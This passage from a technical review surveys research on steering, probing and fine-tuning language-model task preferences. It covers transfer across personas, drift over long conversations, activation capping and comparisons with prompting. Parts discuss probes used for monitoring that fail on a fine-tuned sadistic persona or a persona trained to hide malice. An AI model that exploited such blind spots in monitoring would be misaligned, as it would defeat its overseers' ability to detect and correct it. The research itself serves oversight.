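If steering makes the model value debugging less, its preference for debugging should weaken by about the same amount against every other task. The three tasks from earlier have utility scores of 1.0 for debugging, 0 for the product description and −1.0 for translating a recipe. An edit that lowers debugging's score by 1.5 leaves it at −0.5, between the other two. The table compares this edit with one that has the same average effect on debugging, but whose effect depends on the alternative task. The numbers are invented.

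| Choice | No edit | Debugging's score falls by 1.5 | Same average shift, no consistent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging over product description | 73% | 38% | 62% |
| Debugging over translation | 88% | 62% | 38% |
| Product description over translation | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the last column, the log-odds of choosing debugging fall by 0.5 against the product description and by 2.5 against translation, so the average fall is again 1.5. But the model now prefers debugging to the product description, the product description to translation, and translation to debugging, a cycle that no set of utility scores can produce. A developer who looked only at the average shift would think the two edits were equivalent.

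No one appears to have published a test of whether steered choices remain transitive. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated Elo ratings while steering Claude, but the Elo method assigns ratings to any set of choices, consistent or not. Gilg and colleagues refitted utilities under different prompts and personas, and the same procedure would work with a steering vector in place of the prompt.

To run the test, researchers would give each task the same steering coefficient in every comparison. For example, debugging might always get −0.03 and the other tasks zero. They would collect choices with each pair shown in both orders, fit utility scores to most of the pairs, and predict the rest, then repeat this without steering. If the edit only changes values, the scores should predict held-out choices about as accurately with steering as without it, including how often each task is chosen over the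 other, and steering should not add preference cycles.

The usual design adds the vector to one task in a pair and subtracts it from the other. This doesn't meet the first requirement. A task's coefficient changes sign depending on which task the researcher wants to favour, so its value isn't supposed to stay the same across comparisons.

If the model values tasks on a single scale, steering both tasks should shift the log-odds by the sum of the shifts from steering each one alone. Existing results allow a rough check. Under Gemma's evil persona, steering one task from −0.06 to +0.06 raised its chance of being chosen from about 26% to 72%, a shift of 2.0. Steering both tasks in opposite directions raised it from 6% to 94%, a shift of 5.5, whereas a single scale would predict about 4.0. But these percentages pool many pairs, and the comparison needs log-odds for each pair. Where the model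 strongly favours one task, steering either task alone may leave the choice unchanged while steering both reverses it, which would inflate the combined shift.

### Reading and steering other personas

A developer can't assume a model will always act as the default assistant, because users ask it to play other characters. Gilg and colleagues tested the preference vector on six personas. They chose these from a larger set by measuring each candidate's utilities and avoiding near-duplicates. The six personas were a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has an inner life.

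A probe trained on the assistant might predict another persona's choices only because the two have similar preferences. To check this, the researchers compared the probe's predictions with those made from the assistant's utilities alone. The contrast was clearest for the evil persona, whose utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.15. The assistant's utilities would therefore predict its choices slightly worse than guessing. When the probe was applied to activations produced under the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.24.

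The probe evidently detects something that changes with the persona. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, far too little for an auditor to rely on. Transfer was better on average, with a mean correlation of about 0.44 across all 42 combinations of training persona and different test persona, and every probe beat the comparison based on similar tastes.

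The probes also remain strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among pairs of personas that didn't include the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. If the assistant's probe behaves the same way, its predictions for a model that has slipped into another persona will partly reflect the assistant's preferences.

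Training on several personas reduces this problem. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. The share of variation explained rose from 24% to 50%.

The vectors differ greatly between personas, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues point out that such vectors can still detect the same thing. For example, if the first two entries of an activation were always equal, the perpendicular probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give identical readings. But they might not work equally well for steering, because adding each one changes a different entry.

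The researchers repeated their main two-task steering experiment with the assistant's vector, and it controlled the choices of all six personas. The rate at which the model chose the steered task rose from about 5% at a coefficient of −0.06 to about 95% at +0.06. The increase ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points across personas.

The personas' range is close to the assistant's range of 1% to 99%, but the gap is larger in log-odds. The shift averages roughly 5.9 for the personas and roughly 9.2 for the assistant, so a coefficient calibrated on the assistant would probably be too weak for some personas.

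Under the evil persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, adding the vector to one of two such tasks raised its choice rate above 70%. This difference from the assistant persona supports the earlier suggestion that the assistant already values most harmless tasks too highly for steering to raise their value much further.

### Preference or obedience

Each of these personas came from a prompt, so the vector might only control how closely the model obeys that prompt. Some results fit this reading. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector while the evil persona answered open-ended questions about itself, another model's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The assistant's answers stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. In one example, the model refused to play the evil character without steering but played it willingly with steering.

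The choices between tasks are evidence against the explanation that steering works by making the model obey its persona prompt more strongly. Stronger obedience should push the evil persona towards the harmful task, whichever task receives the vector. Its choice instead followed the vector, even when steering favoured the harmless task. Steering also works on the assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey.

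A narrower version of the objection, which is harder to rule out, is that adding the vector to a task might mark it as the one the persona prompt calls for. The evil persona would then pick the harmless task because it mistook that task for what the prompt wanted. The researchers moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn to make it less prominent. Under the evil persona, the range narrowed from 6–94% to 10–90%, or from 5.5 to 4.4 in log-odds. The effect was weaker but persisted when the persona prompt was no longer beside the tasks.

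Better evidence comes from characters that developers had trained into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, so that no persona prompt was needed. For all eleven characters, a probe trained on the ordinary Llama predicted the character's preferences better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice in its advice, the ordinary model's utilities correlated with the character's at −0.14, while the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25. The researchers picked the best layer for each character, which somewhat inflates the results, and they did not test whether they could steer these models' preferences.

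Simple obedience therefore doesn't explain the results, but Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every explanation based on following instructions. A useful test would be to tell the model to choose whichever task it likes less. If the vector raises the value of debugging, adding it to the debugging task should now make the model avoid that task. The model will still choose debugging if the vector only marks a task as the one to pick.

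### Personas in the weights and a larger model

The results on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B are much less encouraging. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,485 examples to give it a sadistic persona. It then picked the harmful task 78% of the time, and its general knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. The assistant's probe correlated at 0.94 with the assistant's own utilities but only −0.10 with the sadist's, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.71 with the sadist's own utilities but only 0.05 with the assistant's.

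Fine-tuning may have given the model a new way of representing preferences, but fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure to transfer, because probes did transfer to the Llama characters, which were also trained into the weights. The cause could be the larger model, the type of training or the character itself. Prompting Qwen to be a sadist and fine-tuning Gemma into one would help separate these explanations.

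The near-zero correlations are also hard to compare with Gemma's, because the account of this experiment omits the correlation between the sadist's utilities and the assistant's. If that correlation were −0.5, the probe's −0.10 would beat the similar-tastes comparison. Either way, a probe with a correlation that close to zero has no practical use.

Steering failed on Qwen even without a change of persona. The researchers tried six layers at a coefficient of 0.05, and the largest swing was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. At the layer with the largest swing, they raised the coefficient to as high as 2.0, which adds a vector twice as long as a typical activation. The swing stayed between 5 and 17 points, with no clear trend.

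They suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and other research has found that steering along a single direction works less well on such models.

The choice of layers could also explain the Qwen result. On Gemma, steering worked between 27% and 42% of the way through the network and collapsed beyond 56%. On Qwen, the researchers tested layers at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the depth, and tried the larger coefficients only at 79%. If Qwen's useful layers lie at the same relative depth as Gemma's, the experiment skipped all of them. It also used only ten pairs of tasks. The experiment shows that steering can fail even at the layer where an accurate probe performs best, but it is weak evidence that the preference vector can't steer Qwen at all.

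### Drift during a conversation

Even with the same model and no persona prompt, a direction can change its meaning as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly on Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, and measured its performance with a margin:

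margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3.

The researchers then inserted conversations before the questions. In one, the model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

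The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. When the conversation was an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the margin kept reversing as the model switched sides. Stories about similar subjects had much weaker effects. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same reversal as the larger one, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, so more capable models may be more prone to reversal.

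The steering result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to control a preference. Lampinen and colleagues built a steering direction that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" when there is no earlier conversation. Steering with it made the model more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation, but still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness. Success in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee success in another.

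The experiments on factuality did not test preferences. The closest evidence on the preference vector comes from the experiment that moved the evil persona prompt to an earlier turn. Steering weakened without reversing, but the change added only a single exchange. A proper test would repeat a calibrated edit after conversations of increasing length. Some of these conversations should concern the tasks themselves, because the reversals in factuality were limited to the subject under discussion. For instance, the model could complain about debugging for 20 turns before the edit is tested on debugging tasks.

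A model that reasons before it answers also adds to its own context, and might undo a steered choice as it does so. There seems to be no published test of this for task preferences, and Gilg and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off. The outcome is hard to predict. When Lu, Song and Wang steered a model towards a verdict while it wrote out its reasoning, it often invented arguments for that verdict, but they steered its judgments directly. Steering only on the task descriptions in the prompt leaves the reasoning unsteered, so the model may evaluate the tasks afresh each time it restates them.

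Researchers could test whether reasoning weakens the effect of steering by steering a model's choices between the same pairs of tasks with and without reasoning, then comparing the shifts in log-odds. If it does, they could extend the steering to every mention of the tasks in the reasoning and see whether the effect returns.

### Holding the persona steady

If preferences change with the persona, keeping the persona fixed might keep the preferences fixed too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default character. They had three models play 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each. This direction, the assistant axis, runs from the average of the characters' activations to the activations of the default assistant.

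They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns between these models and a user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The drift depends largely on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Testing a preference edit only on coding conversations would miss the conditions in which the persona is least stable.

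To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which corrects an activation only when it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, a vector of length 1. If the axis is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the earlier toy activation (2, −1, 3) has a reading of 3.6. With a threshold of 3, the minimum is 0 and the activation is unchanged. With a threshold of 5, the minimum is −1.4, so the formula adds 1.4v and gives (2.84, −1, 4.12), which has a reading of 5. Ordinary steering would change the activation in both cases.

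The researchers capped activations in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, setting the threshold close to the assistant's usual value. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. When the researchers replayed the user's messages from several long conversations that had gone wrong, the cap kept the model close to its usual behaviour.

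Lu and colleagues didn't measure preferences, and there are two reasons to doubt that the cap would fix them. First, the axis measures how far a persona is from the assistant, not what the persona values. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances, although they would presumably choose very different tasks. Second, the most effective caps were in late layers, at least 70% of the way through the network, whereas patching beyond 56% no longer changed Gemma's choices between tasks. If the capped models work in the same way, the cap may come too late to affect an immediate reply of "A" or "B".

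Researchers could measure a model's utilities before and after a long emotional conversation, with and without the cap. When Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities twice under the same conditions, the two sets correlated at 0.94. If the capped model's utilities before and after the conversation correlated about that strongly, while the uncapped model's did not, the cap would be holding the model's preferences steady.

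## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to choose debugging less often can edit its activations, put an instruction in the prompt, or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the choices it should make. The best method depends on what access the developer has, how exact the change must be and how long it must last.

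### What each method needs

Prompting works on any model that accepts text, including models that outsiders can only query. It needs no training data, and a developer can try a new wording within minutes. But the instruction has to be present in every conversation, and what the user writes can weaken its effect.

Steering requires access to the activations while the model runs, which usually means having the weights. Building the vector also requires data. The impatience vector described earlier came from 250 pairs of answers, and the preference vector from utility scores for 4,000 tasks. Averaging activations takes far less compute than training a model, and adding the vector takes almost none. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly.

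Fine-tuning needs either the weights or a company that will train its model on a customer's examples. It uses the most compute of the three methods, because each training step runs the model and then works backwards through the layers to adjust the weights. It can work with little data, though. Gilg and colleagues needed only 1,485 examples to give Qwen-3.5-122B a sadistic persona. The change stays in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the new preference without a special prompt or steering vector.

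### Telling a model which trade-off to make

The simplest way to set a preference is to state it in numbers. Yamin and colleagues told models how costly a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision were, then asked them to diagnose patients in the four medical areas described earlier. They estimated the cost ratios behind the models' decisions before and after this prompt, and measured how far each ratio had moved towards the requested one:

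progress = 1 − ln(new ratio / requested ratio) / ln(old ratio / requested ratio)

Suppose a model acts as if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt says it is 16 times as bad. The table shows how the researchers would classify some possible results.

| Ratio after the prompt | Progress | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | Wrong direction |
| 8 | 0.5 | Undershot |
| 16 | 1.0 | On target |
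| 32 | 1.5 | Overshot |

They counted progress between 0.8 and 1.2 as on target, which in this example allows any ratio from about 12 to 21.

Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many missed the target. With high reasoning, GPT-5 hit the target most often and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it undershot most often and moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, so it must have done so in more than 25% of settings. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often. The ratio of misses to false alarms moved the wrong way more often than the ratio of deferrals to false alarms.

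After the prompt, the models still followed some trade-off fairly consistently, but often not the one they had been given. Between 74% and 77% of each model's decisions matched the trade-off that best explained them, compared with 61% to 82% before the prompt. A developer who checked only for consistency wouldn't notice the problem.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether revealed preferences could predict how much the prompt would help. For each case, they used the model's reported probabilities to calculate how much the total cost of its decisions would fall if it switched from its old costs to the requested ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. When they replaced the requested costs with the costs the model had adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91, which accounts for about 83% of the variation.

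Only the first figure is a forecast, since the researchers needed the decisions made under the prompt to estimate the adopted costs. The second figure helps trace the forecast errors, which arose mainly because the models didn't fully adopt the requested costs, and much less because the cost calculation described their decisions badly. A developer can therefore use the forecast to decide which models a prompt would improve most, but has to measure the result afterwards.

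### Prompts that change more than they should

Telling models how bad it would be to miss an illness changed the probabilities they reported, even though it has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. Llama's reports differed by 0.22 (root mean square) between prompts with and without this information, compared with 0.10 between repeats of the same question. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 0.16 and 0.09. GPT-5 with high reasoning was much steadier, at 0.11 and 0.09.

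The reverse also happened. Yamin and colleagues gave models an accurate probability for each patient and predicted how much this would help. Their predictions correlated with the actual benefit at −0.26 when they considered only the better probabilities, and at 0.75 when they also allowed for changes in the models' costs, including the reluctance to defer mentioned earlier.

Prompts can also change preferences by describing the situation differently. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in allocation games, and that this apparent dislike of inequality was stronger than in similar experiments with people. Hiding the social context moved the models' choices towards maximising their own payoff, as did steering with learned control vectors. The equal splits were therefore easy to change, and a developer may change such a preference by accident when rewriting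 a prompt.

### Raising risk aversion by prompt or by feature

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and steering as ways to raise a model's risk aversion. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and US Treasuries, which are safer government bonds. For prompting, they told the model to be "10%", "20%" and so on more risk-averse. For steering, they left the prompt unchanged and added increasing multiples of the direction of one SAE feature, labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", to the model's activations. They measured the probability of each answer under both methods.

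Both methods made the model more likely to choose Treasuries, but the probability rose gradually with the feature and jumped with the instruction. The jumps also appeared in GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, and when the researchers used finer steps such as "1%" and "2%". They also report that a coefficient calibrated on one prompt had similar effects on related prompts, while the same instruction might cause a small change, a sudden one or almost none.

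Percentages may be a poor way to ask a model to change its preferences, since it isn't clear what being 20% more risk-averse would mean for a single choice. The cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues used have a definite meaning, and they produced intermediate changes as well as overshoots. The jumps therefore show the limits of percentage instructions more than those of prompting in general.

To see what else the instruction changed, Chen and colleagues sorted 7,278 SAE features into 46 economic topics by generating texts about each topic and recording which features responded. They then compared the features' activity with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse. Activity in the risk-aversion features rose the most, but it also changed in features for other topics, including passive investing and beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the market. The largest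 of these unintended changes was about half the size of the intended one.

The design of this comparison somewhat favours steering. Adding one feature's direction changes little else at the layer where the researcher adds it, though later layers may spread the change to other concepts. More activity in the features for a topic also doesn't prove that the topic affected the choice. For example, an instruction about risk adds financial words to the prompt, and features for related ideas might respond to those words without changing the answer.

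A second experiment tested whether the side effects mattered. The model chose between Project Alpha, with a net present value of $12 million, and Project Beta, with $7 million. Net present value is what a project's future payments are worth today, minus its costs. The prompt gave both projects exactly the same risk, so even a very cautious investor should choose Alpha. The steered model chose Alpha at every strength tested. The prompted model switched to Beta as the instruction grew stronger, while its features for capital budgeting became less active and its features for beta and hedging became more active.

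Chen and colleagues attribute the switch to the unrelated concepts that the prompt had affected. But an instruction to be more risk-averse implies that risk matters to the decision, so the model may have taken the smaller figure as the cautious choice. The extra activity on beta might even reflect the name of the project the model was about to choose. Caution fits less well as an explanation for another test, where the instruction could also make the model wrong about whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates go up. Attitudes to risk have no bearing on that answer. Whatever the cause, the prompt changed answers that should have stayed the same, and steering left them unchanged.

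### Fine control and large changes

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest numbers on how the two methods differ. They had Gemma classify about 2.1 million news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price, and adjusted its optimism either by steering a feature for positive sentiment or by instructing it to be more negative or more positive by some percentage. The two methods' settings are in different units, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

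| Setting | Positive, SAE steering | Positive, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| +30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| +50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Steering moved the share of positive answers in small, orderly steps, but the range from −100 to +100 covered only 0.9 in log-odds. Prompting covered a range about ten times as wide in log-odds, from 0.1% to 92.6%, but no negative instruction produced a share between 0.2% and 67.6%. Raising the positive instruction from 30 to 50 even lowered the share slightly.

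The large changes also made the answers less useful, because a model that calls nearly all news bad no longer separates good news from bad. The researchers simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against shares with bad news, and calculated its Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to how much they vary. The ratio was 4.24 without intervention. Steering the model towards pessimism raised it to 4.51, while the most extreme prompts lowered it to 0.28 and 1.67.

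Steering doesn't always have such a narrow range, since the preference vector gave almost complete control over Gemma-3-27B's choices. *Why Steering Works* also reports that its formula for log-odds at different steering strengths closely fits the measurements. This helps a developer pick an intermediate strength, below the level at which replies deteriorate.

### Why a benchmark favoured prompting

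The *AxBench* benchmark (2025) tested how well prompting, fine-tuning and steering could each bring a chosen concept into the answers of two Gemma-2 models. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with SAE features was not competitive with either.

*AxBench* scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. For scores of 2, 2 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 1.5, but the harmonic mean is

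3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 1.0

Strong steering therefore does badly if it makes the model mention the concept in every sentence without answering the user's question. Prompting has an advantage because the model can already fit a requested subject into a relevant answer.

The financial study also steered a Gemma-2 model with SAE features, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why the results differ. *AxBench* measures how strongly a method affects open-ended text, but not whether it can set the effect at 60% instead of 70%. Chen and colleagues measured intermediate settings and checked whether steering changed answers that should have stayed the same. In their news experiment, prompts moved the answers much further than steering did, which is consistent with *AxBench*.

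Neither study tested a vector built from a model's own choices between tasks, so the ranking could differ for the preference vector. Later work also gives reason to be careful about claims that steering changes nothing else. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared five steering methods on three models and found that edits meant to affect hallucination also shifted political views unpredictably. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, so finding none for one feature on one Gemma model doesn't guarantee the same for another feature or model.

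### Letting users set the strength

Steering's main advantage over prompting is that its strength can vary continuously, which is most useful when people want to adjust a chatbot themselves. Many users find it hard to describe what they want in a prompt. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built steering into three chatbot interfaces, each with a different way to personalise the answers, and tested them with 14 participants. Steering brought the conversations closer to preferences that the chatbot had not been told about. Participants preferred different interfaces, depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and seeing what the system was doing.

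Fourteen people are enough to find problems with an interface but too few to estimate how often steering satisfies users. The study also concerns what users want from an answer rather than which tasks the model would choose. A user can move a slider without knowing anything about activations, but the developer has to make sure that every position works. The developer also has to check combinations of sliders, because the experiments on writing style showed that vectors that work separately can weaken each other when added.

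### Training the preference into the weights

Fine-tuning can aim to make a model choose an option at a specific rate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues used it to move a model's preferences towards those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the public. They had a language model play citizens with profiles based on US census data, then trained the target model to choose between outcomes in the same proportions as this simulated assembly.

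A standard training loss for matching proportions is

loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

where q is the share of the assembly that chose the first option and p is the model's probability of choosing it. The loss is lowest when p equals q. In the running example, the model chooses debugging 73% of the time. If an assembly were evenly split, the loss would be 0.81 at first and would fall to 0.69 once the model also chose debugging half the time. Training that rewarded only the majority's choice would push the model towards 0% or 100% instead.

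An even split is hard to get with an instruction in the prompt because each run is separate, and the model can't check what it chose in the others. It would have to choose at random, and Betley and colleagues found that models asked to do this often still favour the option they prefer.

After retraining, the model showed less political bias, and the change carried over to scenarios it had not seen in training. This is better evidence than success on the training questions would be. But the new scenarios still tested stated choices between outcomes, so they don't show whether the model would also stop shifting its estimates towards causes it favours, for instance, or keep its new preferences under another persona. The training target could also be a problem. If the language model playing the citizens gives them its own views, training towards the assembly will copy those views into the model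 being corrected.

Some researchers have tried to get the results of preference training without changing the weights. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) compute steering vectors from as few as 100 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and add them to the residual stream when the model runs. On small and medium-sized open models, this improved scores in mathematics and coding while preserving general performance. The steered models also did better than models retrained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that adjusts the weights to make preferred responses more likely. Producing the vectors took far less time than retraining.

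These results make steering a plausible substitute for fine-tuning when the goal is better answers to known kinds of question. They don't show that it can replace training a model to prefer some outcomes over others, because a higher mathematics score doesn't show which outcomes a model prefers. A steering vector also offers less protection than retraining if other people run the model, since they can leave the vector out.

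### Which method to use

For a one-off audit, steering is the most informative method if the auditor has the weights. It tests whether an internal valuation affects the choice and leaves the model unchanged. An auditor who can only query the model can instead change one detail of the prompt at a time. In both cases, the auditor should present the options in both orders, count refusals, and compare the results with those from control vectors (for steering) or from rewordings that keep the meaning (for prompting).

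If users will adjust the preference themselves, the choice depends on how many settings they need. Two or three levels, such as "cautious" and "normal", are easier to provide with prompts, which also tend to produce better text. A continuous slider requires steering, limited to the range in which replies stay coherent. Before release, the developer should measure the effect at several slider positions on tasks not used for calibration, and repeat this in long conversations and with combinations of settings. With either method, the developer also needs to check whether the model's unrelated choices change. All these measurements have to be repeated after an update to the model's weights, because the existing vector or prompt may not suit the new weights.

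Fine-tuning suits a permanent change, especially one that must persist when other people run the model. Trying the change with a prompt first is an easy way to discover unwanted consequences. The developer should keep a copy of the original weights. After training, the developer needs to refit the utility scores on the whole pool of options, including those not in the training examples, and retest the model's general abilities, its refusals and its choices under other personas.

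Fine-tuning also requires retraining any probe used for monitoring. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the probe trained on the assistant could no longer predict the model's preferences.
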